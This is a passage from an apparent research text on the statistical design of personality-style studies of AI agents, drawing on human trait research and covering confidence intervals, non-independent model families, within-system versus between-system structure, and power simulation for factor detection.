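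A smaller study the following year gave a similar result. In *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, Mischel (2004) recounts how Theodore Newcomb observed 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp. Newcomb looked for extraversion in daily records of behavior such as how much each boy talked at meals. The average correlation across situations was about 0.14.

Walter Mischel had made such findings famous in his 1968 book, *Personality and Assessment*. He argued that personality researchers had misdirected their search by assuming that a more conscientious person would be more conscientious than others in nearly every situation. *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency* (Diener and Larsen, 1984) summarizes Seymour Epstein's 1979 reply, which showed that, across several kinds of response, reliability rises as researchers average over more occasions.

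The Spearman-Brown formula shows how much aggregation could raise reliability in the older studies. With a mean correlation of 0.23, the sum of nine honesty tests has a reliability of 0.73. With Newcomb's 0.14, the sum over 21 situations has a reliability of 0.77. These figures assume that further tests or situations would correlate as weakly as the original ones did, and Newcomb's 0.14 comes from only 51 boys. Still, correlations this low don't prove that no general trait exists.

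A child's average score on the same test over ten days shows reliably how that child behaves on that test, but it may show little about other tests. In a study of college students, Mischel and a colleague observed conscientiousness repeatedly in places such as the classroom, the dormitory and the library. Each student behaved consistently in similar situations over time, but behaviour varied a great deal between types of situation. The students' own sense of how consistent they were tracked their consistency over time and was unrelated to their consistency across situations. A researcher who watches an agent do the same thing in 30 runs of one task could easily mistake that for consistency across tasks.

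Mischel accepts that averages over many situations reveal stable and useful overall differences between people, but he objects that they hide how each person's behavior varies between situations. One person may be aggressive towards subordinates and friendly towards superiors, while another does the reverse, and both may have the same average. In a later summer-camp study, he and his colleagues found that such patterns were stable for individual children. An agent that persists through tool errors but gives up when a user criticizes it could have the same persistence score as an agent with the opposite pattern. Anyone deciding where to deploy them would want separate scores for each situation.

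Fleeson (2004), in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, concludes that traits predict momentary behaviour weakly and long-run trends very well, so both sides of that debate were right. The formulas imply the same when correlations are low and positive. The idea of a broad honesty trait has survived. Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018), in *Who lies?*, reanalysed 16 studies of dishonest behaviour, starting from the established finding that people who score higher on a trait called Honesty-Humility cheat less. Given the number of children, the 1928 correlations therefore support calling shared variance "present", but they don't show that honesty is a single factor.

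### Executive functions

Executive functions are mental processes that control other processes, for example by suppressing a habitual response. Miyake and colleagues (2000) gave 137 students nine tasks, three for each of three executive functions: shifting between tasks, updating working memory and inhibiting responses. They found three distinct but correlated factors. Three tasks alone can't test whether a single factor underlies them, but the three-factor model of all nine tasks has 24 degrees of freedom, so the data could have contradicted it.

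Paap and Sawi report loadings of 0.40 to 0.71 across that group's studies. When the group reanalysed its data with a common factor for all nine tasks, updating and shifting remained separate factors, but inhibition did not. The account of inhibition therefore changed with the model, even though the tasks were the same.

The choice of tasks also mattered. Researchers asking whether bilingual people have better executive control often measured inhibition with the Simon task, in which people must ignore where a stimulus appears on the screen. Miyake's group had never included that task in its factor analyses. In one study that Paap and Sawi cite, Simon scores correlated at −0.01 with scores on the flanker task, in which people must ignore distracting symbols beside a target. Paap and Sawi themselves gave 120 students four common tasks and derived 13 measures. Most correlations between difference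 scores were not statistically significant, and many were near zero. A bilingual advantage on one of these tasks would therefore be weak evidence of a general advantage in executive control.

Low correlations here are hard to interpret because the tasks may be bad at ranking people. Conway and colleagues note that psychologists designed the Stroop and flanker tasks for experiments, and that the tasks measure individual differences poorly. An experimenter wants an effect that nearly everyone shows to about the same degree, but a correlational study needs the effect to vary from person to person.

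Karr, Areshenkoff and colleagues reviewed factor analyses of 46 samples, totalling 9,756 people, in *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions* (2018). They then simulated 5,000 samples from each of 21 published correlation tables and fitted seven competing models to them. No model consistently converged and fitted well. Among adults, the most successful model had a common factor plus specific factors for updating and shifting, and it met the criteria for convergence and fit only about 41% of the time. Among children and adolescents, the most successful was a single-factor model, which met them 32% to 36% of the time. Karr and colleagues suspect that journals have favoured well-fitting models from samples too small for the results to replicate.

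A later meta-analysis reports more encouraging loadings, but they may be inflated. Rosales, Wong and Looney (2023), in *The Psychometric Structure of Executive Functions*, combined ten studies with 2,478 people and report mean loadings of 0.85 for shifting, 0.80 for updating and 0.55 for inhibition. They averaged the loadings after applying Fisher's transformation, which stretches high correlations, and they do not say that they converted the averages back. If they did not, the ordinary loadings would be about 0.69, 0.66 and 0.50. Those values would fit better with the earlier range of 0.40 to 0.71, and with their complaint that the factors leave too much variance unexplained.

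After testing thousands of people over two decades, psychologists agree that many of these tasks share some variance but still disagree about how many factors there are. A study of eight AI systems with three tasks per trait is unlikely to settle the equivalent question for AI.

### Risk preference

In research on risk preference, the findings depended largely on the method of measurement. For *Risk Preference Shares the Psychometric Structure of Major Psychological Traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 39 measures to 1,507 adults. Some were questionnaires about willingness to take risks, some asked how often people did risky things such as smoking, and some were behavioural tasks with real money at stake, such as choosing between lotteries.

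The questionnaires showed a general factor of risk preference, which extended to the reports of risky activities. The factor was highly stable when 109 of the participants returned six months later. But the behavioural tasks correlated only weakly with the questionnaires and with each other. Researchers who used only questionnaires would therefore have concluded that a general factor exists, while researchers who used only lottery tasks could have concluded that it doesn't.

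One explanation is that the behavioural tasks hide a real factor because they are noisy and each depends on something peculiar to it, such as skill with probabilities. Another is that people answer all the questionnaires from the same self-image, which would make them partly duplicates. The link to smoking and similar activities counts against the second explanation, but not decisively, because those measures were also self-reports. Doris cites a similar split in personality research, where self-reports and observed behaviour often correlate minimally or not at all. A battery for AI agents that mixes questions about what the system would do with tasks in which it acts could have the same problem, so researchers should examine the two sets separately before combining them.

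### Where AI systems differ from people

AI systems are much easier to test repeatedly than people. A child who has taken a cheating test once may recognize it the second time, but a researcher can usually reset an AI system so that it has no memory of the first attempt. In human studies, researchers often can't tell whether a low correlation reflects chance or a real difference between situations. With AI agents, they can run the tests enough times to average out nearly all the chance variation.

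Reruns do not remove the part of a score that is stable but specific to the task. Suppose that, in a single run, a general factor accounts for 20% of the variance in each task's scores, stable task-specific differences account for 40%, and luck accounts for the other 40%. Single runs of two tasks then correlate at 0.20. Averaging 30 runs shrinks the luck from 0.40 to about 0.013, and the correlation rises to 0.20/0.613, or 0.33. Putting these correlations into the Spearman-Brown formula gives:

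| Design | Runs per system | Reliability as a sample of the domain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 tasks, 1 run each | 4 | 0.50 |
| 4 tasks, 30 runs each | 120 | 0.66 |
| 4 tasks, unlimited runs | unlimited | 0.67 |
| 16 tasks, 1 run each | 16 | 0.80 |
| 16 tasks, 30 runs each | 480 | 0.89 |

Sixteen tasks run once each do better than four tasks run any number of times. Writing a good task takes far more work than rerunning one, so researchers studying agents will be tempted to run a few tasks many times.

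Human correlations are also a poor guide to how large the correlations between tasks will be in AI systems. Newcomb's boys were all of broadly similar ability, whereas a study of agents may compare a small, old model with the best one available. Such differences in ability can raise the correlations between tasks even if there is no general disposition. Hartshorne and May had thousands of children, so they could estimate a correlation of 0.23 with precision. With eight systems, an observed correlation of 0.23 has a 95% interval from about −0.57 to 0.80, and adding tasks to the battery does not narrow it.

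## How many AI systems are being compared

A correlation between two tasks has one data point per system, so the number of systems determines how precisely a study can estimate it. Statisticians usually calculate the precision with a formula by Ronald Fisher, which first converts the correlation *r* to

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

Across repeated studies with new systems, *z* would vary with a standard error of about 1/√(*N* − 3), where *N* is the number of systems in each study. The 95% interval for *z* extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, and converting its ends back to correlations gives the interval for the correlation.

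With eight systems and an observed correlation of 0.70, *z* is 0.867 and the standard error is 1/√5 = 0.447. The interval for *z* is −0.009 to 1.744, so the interval for the correlation is about −0.01 to 0.94, which just includes zero. With 24 systems, the number Petrova and Burden tested, a correlation of 0.54 has an interval of about 0.17 to 0.77. This interval excludes zero, but if both tasks load equally on a factor, the loadings could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9.

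| Systems | Interval if *r* = 0.20 | Interval if *r* = 0.50 | Interval if *r* = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.59 to 0.79 | −0.32 to 0.89 | −0.01 to 0.94 |
| 15 | −0.35 to 0.65 | −0.02 to 0.81 | 0.29 to 0.89 |
| 24 | −0.22 to 0.56 | 0.12 to 0.75 | 0.41 to 0.86 |
| 50 | −0.08 to 0.45 | 0.26 to 0.68 | 0.52 to 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.00 to 0.38 | 0.34 to 0.63 | 0.58 to 0.79 |

Each further gain in precision also requires adding more systems than the one before. Halving the standard error of an eight-system study requires a total of 23 systems, and halving it again requires 83.

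The mean of several correlations varies less from sample to sample than a single correlation does. If the true correlation between every pair of four tasks is 0.49, then with eight systems the standard error is about 0.29 for a single correlation and 0.19 for the mean of all six. These figures are rough because they come from large-sample formulas. Adding tasks helps only up to a point, since all the correlations come from the same eight systems. Even with an unlimited number of tasks, the standard error of the mean would be about 0.13.

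Fisher's formula assumes that scores are roughly normal, and in a small sample one unusual system can change the correlation a great deal. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked 25 language models to rate their own behaviour and had people rate samples of the models' writing. Self-rated verbosity correlated at 0.40 with human-rated verbosity. Fisher's formula gives an interval of 0.01 to 0.69. Contreras instead used a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the 25 models with replacement and recalculates the correlation, and got −0.18 to 0.70. One model, GPT-5.4 Nano, rated itself 3.7 standard deviations less verbose than average, and the human raters also rated it the least verbose. Recalculated from the rounded scores that Contreras prints for each model, the correlation is about 0.35 with GPT-5.4 Nano and 0.11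 without it.

### What more runs buy

More runs per cell make each system's score more reliable. By the attenuation formula from the previous section, this raises the correlation a study can expect to observe towards the true correlation, which is what unlimited runs would give.

Suppose a task is pass or fail, the average success rate is 0.5, and success rates vary across systems with a standard deviation of 0.2. A single outcome then has a variance of 0.25, of which 0.04 comes from differences between systems, so one run has a reliability of 0.04/0.25 = 0.16. The Spearman-Brown formula, with runs in place of tasks, gives the reliability of an average over several runs. If two such tasks truly correlate at 0.49, a study of eight systems can expect the following:

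| Runs per cell | Reliability | Expected correlation | 95% interval around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.08 | −0.66 to 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.32 | −0.50 to 0.84 |
| 30 | 0.85 | 0.42 | −0.41 to 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.47 | −0.36 to 0.88 |
| unlimited | 1.00 | 0.49 | −0.33 to 0.89 |

The first 30 runs are worth having because the correlation would nearly vanish without them. More runs after that help little, and the interval stays very wide no matter how many are added.

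Researchers can also use the attenuation formula in reverse, dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities. In Contreras's study, the human ratings of verbosity had a reliability of only 0.31, so even a perfect measure of verbosity would be expected to correlate with them at only √0.31 = 0.56. Correcting for this raises the observed correlation from 0.40 to 0.71. It also widens the interval from (−0.18, 0.70) to roughly (−0.32, 1.25), although a correlation cannot exceed 1. The corrected value is a better estimate of the true correlation, but the correction adds no information.

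### Systems from the same family

AI systems are rarely independent draws from a larger population, although the analysis so far assumes they are. A developer's models usually share training data and methods, and many are modified copies of the same base model.

Suppose a study compares four models from each of two developers. One developer trains its models to be cautious and brief, and the other trains for neither. Caution and brevity will correlate strongly across the eight models, but this is almost no evidence about whether the two traits go together in general, because any two traits on which the developers differ must correlate, either positively or negatively.

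Researchers have found several signs of such dependence:

- *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) lists 21 public models with the same architecture, which all descend from just six models that developers trained from scratch. It also presents evidence that Miqu-70B, from the French company Mistral, is not independent of Meta's Llama 2-70B. A developer's name is therefore not a sure guide to ancestry.
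- *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) ranked adjectives by how much they affected each model's responses. The rankings were nearly unrelated for models from different families (0.12 for one pair, −0.04 for another) but correlated at 0.44 for two OpenAI models. That is only one pair of relatives, so it is weak evidence by itself.
- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at cases where two models both answered wrongly. They gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in a dataset of 349 models and 60% of the time in one of 71, about double the baseline or more. Models agreed more if they shared a developer or were of similar size, but accurate models also agreed more. A study of only the best model from each developer may therefore still overstate how many independent systems it has.

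Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this kind of problem, called the design effect. If *n* systems come in families of *m* each, then

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,\text{ICC}}$$

where ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variance in scores that lies between families. If 24 systems come from six developers with four systems each, and half the variance is between developers, the effective number is 24/(1 + 3 × 0.5) = 9.6. The interval for a correlation of 0.54 then widens from 0.17–0.77 to about −0.16 to 0.88. At an ICC of 0.2 the effective number is 15, and at 0.8 it is about 7.

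Statisticians derived this formula for the precision of a mean, so it is only a rough guide for correlations. If two tasks are truly unrelated, dependence between systems inflates the variance of the tasks' observed correlation by a factor of about 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC₁ × ICC₂, because related systems distort it only to the extent that they resemble each other on both tasks. In the example, this factor is 1.75 rather than 2.5, so the 24 systems count as about 14. A correlation of 0.54 would then be on the edge of statistical significance. Researchers seldom know the ICC for a disposition and can't estimate it well from 24 systems, so they should report results for several assumed ICCs.

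If there are enough families, it is better to model them explicitly. Linguists have the same problem, since related languages inherit features from a common ancestor. *Computational Typology* (2025) uses a statistical model that splits each language's position into a part it shares with its family and a part of its own, and estimates the correlations between features separately for each. This model fitted the data far better than one that treated languages as independent. Two grammatical features (where affixes attach to a word, and whether a language uses prepositions or postpositions) were clearly correlated across families, but it was unclear from the model whether they were also correlated within families.

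Estimating a correlation between developers requires many developers. With only three, *N* − 3 is zero, so Fisher's formula gives no confidence interval. Researchers with a sample that small can at least check whether the result holds when they include only one system per developer or drop each developer in turn.

### Counting each model once

Treating repeated runs of the same model as separate systems inflates the sample size. Contreras gave 240 self-description items to 25 models 30 times each and used the first 15 runs to look for factors, which produced 375 rows of data. A correlation of 0.30 would have a 95% confidence interval of 0.20 to 0.39 if all 375 rows were independent, but −0.11 to 0.62 with 25 independent models.

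Contreras avoided this mistake by giving each row a weight of 1/15, so that each model counts once. The analysis found five factors, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. To check that run-to-run noise had not produced them, Contreras also averaged each model's runs into a single row and repeated the analysis. The factors were almost the same, with a Tucker congruence of at least 0.99 for each. (Tucker's congruence measures how similar two sets of loadings are. It is 1 for identical patterns, and researchers conventionally read 0.95 or more as the same factor.)

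The factors also replicated in the other 15 runs, with a congruence of at least 0.957, but those runs came from the same 25 models. As Contreras points out about the stability of the scores, agreement between runs shows that each model answers consistently, but not whether the factors would appear in a new sample of models.

The 25 models came from 17 developers, and Contreras repeated the analysis 17 times, leaving out one developer each time. At least 90% of the items stayed on their original factor in every run. But without OpenAI's four models, the congruence for verbosity fell to 0.61, which is too low to call it the same factor. GPT-5.4 Nano, one of those four, may account for much of the drop. Contreras therefore does not claim that the five factors are independent of this pool of models, and says the effective sample is smaller than 25.

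The study therefore supports a claim about differences in how these 25 models, as released by early 2026, describe themselves. It doesn't show that their behaviour differs in the same way. Self-ratings correlated with human ratings of the models' behaviour at only 0.09 on average (interval −0.07 to 0.18). The human ratings were noisy, but they correlated at 0.51 with ratings by other language models, so they weren't only noise.

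### Variants of one model as the population

Developers release a limited number of distinct models, but researchers can make as many variants of each as they like. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) used three models: Qwen3.5-9B, its base model, and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They tried to strengthen 24 traits in each model, one at a time, using an instruction, eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 examples, or reinforcement learning that rewarded the trait. They did not use every method on every model. For seven traits, they also fine-tuned the models in the opposite direction.

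A language model then scored each variant on all 24 traits. Hunter and colleagues discarded variants in which the intended trait had not changed, leaving 89, 75 and 73 variants of the three models. They ran a factor analysis on 19 of the traits, separately for each model.

Three factors appeared in all three models and accounted for about half the variance:

1. Narcissism, claims of superintelligence, appetite for risk, power-seeking and sycophancy.
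2. Agreeableness and caring about the user, as opposed to punitiveness.
3. Honesty-humility, cooperation and rule-based ethics.

The congruence between each model's factors and the average of the other two models' factors was at least 0.92, whereas shuffled data reached 0.58 only 5% of the time. The number of variants also mattered. When the analysis included only the 14 to 18 fine-tuned variants per model that strengthened a trait, the data supported one or two factors.

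This design supports a different kind of claim from Contreras's. It shows which traits tend to move together when someone tries to change a given model's behavior, which is useful to a developer planning to fine-tune that model. It doesn't show that separately developed systems differ along the same three dimensions, because the study compares only three systems, two of which are closely related.

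Even within one model, 89 variants provide fewer than 89 independent observations. Of the Qwen3.5-9B variants, 82 were attempts to strengthen one of 24 traits, with up to four methods per trait, and variants aimed at the same trait often resemble each other. With 3.7 variants per trait and an illustrative intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.4, the design effect would reduce the effective sample size from 89 to about 43. The population also depends on which traits the researchers chose to strengthen, just as the results of a battery depend on which tasks they chose.

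The agreement between the three models is impressive, but it could come partly from the example answers, which were the same for all three. An answer written to show narcissism will probably show some appetite for risk too. Hunter and colleagues say they can't cleanly separate the effects of the examples from properties of the models.

Some evidence also counts against reading the factors as common causes. If one variable underlay both narcissism and low honesty-humility, and training on either trait moved that variable, then training on either should change the other. Fine-tuning for honesty-humility did lower narcissism, by 0.59 standard deviations of the transformed scores, but fine-tuning for narcissism lowered honesty-humility by only 0.08. Across all pairs of traits, the effect of fine-tuning for one trait on the other poorly predicted the reverse effect (a rank correlation of 0.18),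 although the prediction was much better with reinforcement learning (0.56). Factor analysis can't detect such asymmetries because correlations are symmetric.

### From a factor across systems to a trait in one system

A factor estimated across AI systems describes how they differ from each other, so even a perfect estimate from a thousand independent systems would not show that any one of them has a stable trait.

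In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) argue that differences in a factor may cause differences between people's scores, but that a model of those differences does not apply to the individual person. To draw causal conclusions about one person, they argue, researchers have to model what happens within that person. Weinberger objected that a factor can be a cause only if it is a cause within each subject. In *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom (2015) credits this objection with spelling out the strong assumptions behind such models. On either view, correlations between people are not enough to establish what happens within one person.

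The condition for generalizing from a group to its individual members is called ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if the averages and variation across a group also hold for each member over time. According to *When Average Isn't Good Enough*, the psychologist Peter Molenaar was apparently the first to connect this idea from physics to the problem of generalizing from groups to individuals.

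Human data often do not meet the condition. *Person, Population, Mechanism* describes a study of six samples by Fisher and colleagues (not the Fisher of the formula). More fearful people avoided more, but when the researchers followed individuals over time, some showed no link between fear and avoidance, and a few avoided less when they were more afraid. Molenaar and a colleague factor-analysed personality questionnaires that individuals had answered repeatedly, and found that the number of factors varied from person to person.

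Two behaviors of AI agents could easily be positively correlated across systems but negatively correlated within one system. Systems that gather more information may also check their work more, because some developers train for thoroughness. But when a single system has a fixed budget of steps, gathering more information leaves fewer steps for checking.

Repeated runs can't reveal which is true if each run is a separate conversation under the same conditions. Run 7 of one task is unrelated to run 7 of another, so they can't be meaningfully paired. To find out how behaviours vary together within a system, a researcher has to change something that could affect both tasks, such as the system prompt or the training, and then measure both. Hunter and colleagues do this with their variants, so their factors are closer to a within-system structure than anything a comparison of 25 released models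 could produce. But such a structure describes how a model changes, and a trait that a one-line instruction can shift is stable only while that instruction stays the same.

A single system's scores can also vary a lot across tasks even when a general factor exists. Suppose a system is one standard deviation above average on the factor and every task has a loading of 0.7. Its expected score on each task is 0.7 standard deviations above average, but the task-specific part of the score has a standard deviation of 0.71. The system will therefore score below average on about one task in six.

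A claim about one system doesn't require a factor. If an agent retries after nearly every setback in 16 varied tasks, under several different prompts, that is good reason to call it persistent in that domain, whatever other systems do.

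## Estimating power by simulation

Before running a study, a researcher can estimate how often it would detect a general factor by simulating AI systems that have one. A computer generates scores for, say, eight simulated systems, with the scores depending partly on a factor of a chosen size. It analyses them exactly as the researcher plans to analyse the real data, and repeats both steps thousands of times. The share of simulated studies that detect the factor is the design's estimated power for a factor of that size.

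Formulas give a rough answer faster than simulation, but they usually assume that systems are independent and scores are roughly normal. A simulation can include the details a real study may have, such as three models from one developer, ten runs per task, and one task on which nearly every system succeeds.

### The procedure

1. Fix the numbers of systems, tasks and runs per cell, for example 8, 4 and 10.
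2. Plant a factor. Draw each system's position on it at random and give each task a loading. The loading should be the smallest one that would matter for the study's claim.
3. Add family dependence, by making systems from the same developer resemble each other both on the factor and on the task-specific parts.
4. Turn the results into realistic scores. Convert each system's standing on a task into a success rate, with averages taken from pilot runs, and draw ten passes or failures at that rate.
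5. Apply the exact decision rule planned for the real data, including what happens if the software fails to find a solution or if every system gets the same score.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 thousands of times. The share of detections is the power.
7. Repeat everything with all loadings at zero. The share of detections is now the false-positive rate.
8. Repeat everything with two factors, and count how often the rule leads to the conclusion that there is one.

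In pseudocode, with Φ as the normal curve's cumulative probability (it turns any number into a rate between 0 and 1):

```
simulate_study(loadings):
    F = systems' positions on the factor(s), partly shared within families
    for each task i:
        e = task-specific parts, partly shared within families
        x = loadings[i] * F + sqrt(1 - variance due to F) * e
        rate = Φ(easiness[i] + spread[i] * x)
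        score[i] = binomial(runs, rate) / runs
    return score

detection_rate(loadings):
    count = 0
    repeat 10,000 times:
        if planned_rule(simulate_study(loadings)) == "one factor":
            count = count + 1
    return count / 10,000

power          = detection_rate(one factor, all loadings 0.7)
false_positive = detection_rate(all loadings 0)
wrongly_one    = detection_rate(two factors, two tasks on each)
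```

With 10,000 repetitions, the standard error of each rate is at most half a percentage point. With 400, it can be as high as 2.5 points, which is usually precise enough to choose between designs.

The power figure can't be interpreted without a run that has no factor. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) includes a power simulation for a study of AI agents, and the same logic applies even though it tested a slope rather than a factor. The simulation drew 400 artificial data sets per setting, with the variation between tasks fitted to pilot runs, and compared three ways of computing the predictor. The "naive" way had the highest detection rate, or tied for it, at every effect size. But it also found an effect in 19% to 20% of data sets that had none, compared with 7% to 10% for the two alternatives. Much of its apparent power therefore came from a tendency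 to detect effects whether or not they were present.

The no-factor run also has to include the dependence between systems from the same developer. In the previous section's example of 24 systems from six developers, this dependence multiplied the variance of a correlation between unrelated tasks by about 1.75. A test designed to have a 5% false-positive rate would then have a rate of about 11%. A simulation that treated the systems as independent would wrongly give 5%.

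### Rules for detecting any shared variance

The choice of decision rule can matter as much as the number of systems. Bartlett's test of sphericity is a common first step in factor analysis. According to Quantargo's *check_sphericity*, a documentation page for the statistical language R, it tests whether a correlation matrix differs significantly from an identity matrix, in which every correlation between tasks is zero. With *n* systems and *p* tasks, the statistic is

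$$\chi^2 = -\left(n-1-\frac{2p+5}{6}\right)\ln|R|$$

where |*R*|, the determinant of the correlation matrix, is 1 if all the correlations are zero and shrinks towards 0 as they grow.

With four tasks, the test has six degrees of freedom (one per correlation), and the statistic must exceed 12.6 to be significant at the 5% level. If the tasks are unrelated, the statistic averages about 6. If every task loads 0.7 on a factor, each correlation is 0.49 and |*R*| is 0.33. With eight systems, the factor adds about 5.4 to the average, bringing it to 11.4, which is below the threshold, and the power is about 36%. With 24 systems, the factor adds about 23 and the power is about 97%.

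Bartlett's test spreads its attention over every possible pattern of correlations. A general factor predicts a particular pattern, in which the correlations are positive on the whole, so a researcher can simply test whether their mean is above zero. If every pair of tasks has the same true correlation ρ, the variance of the mean inter-task correlation is approximately

$$\frac{2(1-\rho)^2\,(1+(p-1)\rho)^2}{p(p-1)(n-1)}$$

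With unrelated tasks, ρ is 0 and the variance of the mean correlation reduces to 2/(*p*(*p* − 1)(*n* − 1)). For four tasks and eight systems, the standard error is √(2/84) = 0.154, so a one-sided 5% test indicates shared variance if the mean correlation exceeds 1.645 × 0.154 = 0.25. If the true correlations are all 0.49, the mean has a standard error of 0.194 and exceeds 0.25 about 89% of the time.

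These are large-sample approximations for four tasks with equal loadings and independent systems:

| Loading of every task | Bartlett, 8 systems | Bartlett, 24 systems | Mean test, 8 systems | Mean test, 24 systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 36% | 97% | 89% | over 99% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 42% | 49% | 84% |
| 0.33 | 6% | 11% | 21% | 37% |

The last row matches the average correlation of 0.107 among the alignment evaluations described in the first section. Bartlett's test would be nearly useless at that correlation, since even with 24 systems it would detect the factor only about twice as often as it raises a false alarm.

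The figures for eight systems are rough, and those for the mean test are probably several points too high. One reason is that correlations in a small sample run slightly low on average. Another is that the mean correlation has a skewed distribution when the tasks are unrelated, because if task 1 happens to correlate with tasks 2 and 3, those two tend to correlate with each other as well. The true false-positive rate at a cutoff of 0.25 is therefore about 6%. A researcher can get a better cutoff by shuffling each task's scores among the systems many times and taking the 95th percentile of the shuffled means. (Plain shuffling breaks up the families too, so it doesn't solve the problem of related systems.)

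The assumption of equal correlations affects the power estimate but not the test itself, because all the correlations are zero when there is no factor. The assumption about signs matters more. If two tasks load 0.7 and the other two load −0.7, the mean correlation is −0.16 and the one-sided test will almost never detect the factor, while Bartlett's test has the same power as before. So the researcher must decide, before seeing the data, which direction on each task counts as "more" of the trait. Reversing the scoring of tasks afterwards to make the correlations positive would inflate the false-positive rate.

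Published power figures are hard to apply to designs this small. Reddon and Jackson (1984), in *A note on testing the sphericity hypothesis with Bartlett's test*, simulated the sample sizes that Bartlett's test needs and found that two earlier approximations were biased when all the correlations were equal, which had led to errors in recommended sample sizes. Cornell, Young and colleagues (1992) did simulate small designs, with 10 to 30 subjects and 3 to 9 measures, but their eight tests concern a different kind of sphericity, the one that matters in repeated-measures experiments, where all differences between conditions should have the same variance. Standardized tasks that all correlate at 0.49 satisfy that condition perfectly, so those tests have no power to detect the factor of interest here.

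### Parallel analysis

Many factor analysts would look at eigenvalues instead of using either test. The first eigenvalue of a correlation matrix is the variance of the weighted combination of tasks that varies most across systems (for weights whose squares add up to 1). If *p* tasks all correlate at ρ, it equals 1 + (*p* − 1)ρ. The eigenvalues add up to *p*, so the largest one exceeds 1 in any real data set. Henry Kaiser's old rule, which counts every eigenvalue above 1 as a factor, therefore always yields at least one factor, even in pure noise.

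Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, compares the eigenvalues of the observed data with those of data that have no factor. The researcher shuffles each task's scores among the systems, recalculates the eigenvalues, and repeats this thousands of times. The first factor counts as real if its eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile of the first eigenvalues from the shuffled data.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied parallel analysis to capability benchmarks in samples about the size of a small agent study. With four benchmarks, the first eigenvalue was 3.66 for 8 models and 3.73 for 22, far above the cutoffs of 2.44 and 1.81. A disposition factor would be harder to detect. If four tasks each had a loading of 0.7, the true first eigenvalue would be 2.47, about level with the cutoff for 8 models, so parallel analysis would find the factor perhaps somewhat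 more than half the time. With loadings of 0.5, the true value would be 1.75, below the cutoff at both sample sizes.

Simulations of larger samples give similar results. *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* found that parallel analysis did well when common factors strongly influenced the variables but severely underperformed when that influence was weak. The same questionnaire can also yield different numbers of factors in different samples. *Measurement reliability, construct validity, and transparent reporting* reports parallel analyses of 19 psychological measures that many laboratories had used. Of these analyses, 62.9% gave one factor, 22.3% gave two, 4.7% gave three or more, and the rest did not converge.

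### Weak factors spread over many tasks

For a weak factor, adding tasks can help as much as adding systems. By the variance formula, if every task loads 0.5 and there are eight systems, going from four tasks to eight raises the power of the mean test from 49% to about 82%. Tripling the number of systems instead would give 84%. With 24 systems and an average correlation of 0.107, going from 4 tasks to 12 raises the power from 37% to about 90%. A new task adds a correlation with every existing task, and a test of the mean pools them all. (The extra tasks have to be separate ones, not rewordings.)

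Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, shows the same effect at a much larger scale. Ali tested whether groups of multiple-choice questions tend to be answered right or wrong together, starting within single models. Each row of data was one of 100 passes by a model over 500 questions. Only questions that the model got right on 5% to 95% of passes were informative, which left 43 for Qwen2.5-7B and 173 for Llama-3-8B.

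To measure power, Ali simulated data with the same success rates and gave each pass a random number that influenced some of the questions. A factor counted as detected if the largest eigenvalue exceeded a theoretical limit for unrelated questions.

| Planted factor | Detected with 43 questions | Detected with 173 questions |
|---|---|---|
| On every question, correlations of about 0.025 | 47% | 100% |
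| On nine random questions, correlations of about 0.1 | 23% | 11% |

Correlations of 0.025 are far too small to detect individually in 100 passes, but the true first eigenvalue adds them up. It is about 1 + 42 × 0.025 = 2.05 with 43 questions and 1 + 172 × 0.025 = 5.3 with 173. The cluster of nine questions has an eigenvalue of about 1.8 with either number of questions, while the limit it must exceed rises from 2.74 to 5.36. Adding questions therefore made the diffuse factor easier to find but the cluster harder. When nothing was planted, the rule still found a factor in 4.6% of simulations using one model's success rates and 8.3% using the other's.

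The detection rates don't transfer to dispositions. Each row of data is a pass of one model, so the planted factor makes passes differ, whereas a disposition factor makes systems differ. The data also have 100 rows, more than four times as many as 24 systems would give. And four tasks leave little to pool, because correlations of 0.025 would give a first eigenvalue of only 1.075. The contrast between the two rows of the table should carry over, though. Detecting a trait that shows weakly on every task takes a long battery, but a long battery may hide a trait that shows on only a few tasks.

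### One factor or two

None of the rules so far distinguishes one factor from two. Suppose tasks 1 and 2 depend on one trait, tasks 3 and 4 depend on an unrelated one, and all loadings are 0.7. The correlations are 0.49 within each pair and zero across pairs, with a mean of 0.16. The one-sided mean test will be positive about 33% of the time with 8 systems and 58% with 24. A positive result correctly shows that some tasks share variance, but a researcher who takes it as evidence that a general disposition exists will reach a false conclusion at those rates.

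The remedy is to also test the fit of the one-factor model, but only after another test has shown that the tasks share variance. The model fits uncorrelated tasks too, so using the fit test alone to detect a factor gives a false-positive rate of roughly 95%.

Even then it often misses a second factor. Take the earlier example of two pairs of tasks that correlate at 0.49 within pairs and 0.10 across them. By a rough calculation, the chi-square test of fit (which has two degrees of freedom for four tasks) rejects the one-factor model about 14% of the time with 8 systems and 52% with 24. Here is how often a researcher would then declare a single factor, if the two tests were independent of each other:

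| Systems | Mean test positive | One-factor model not rejected | Wrongly declares one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 45% | 86% | 39% |
| 24 | 79% | 48% | 38% |
| 50 | 96% | 12% | 12% |

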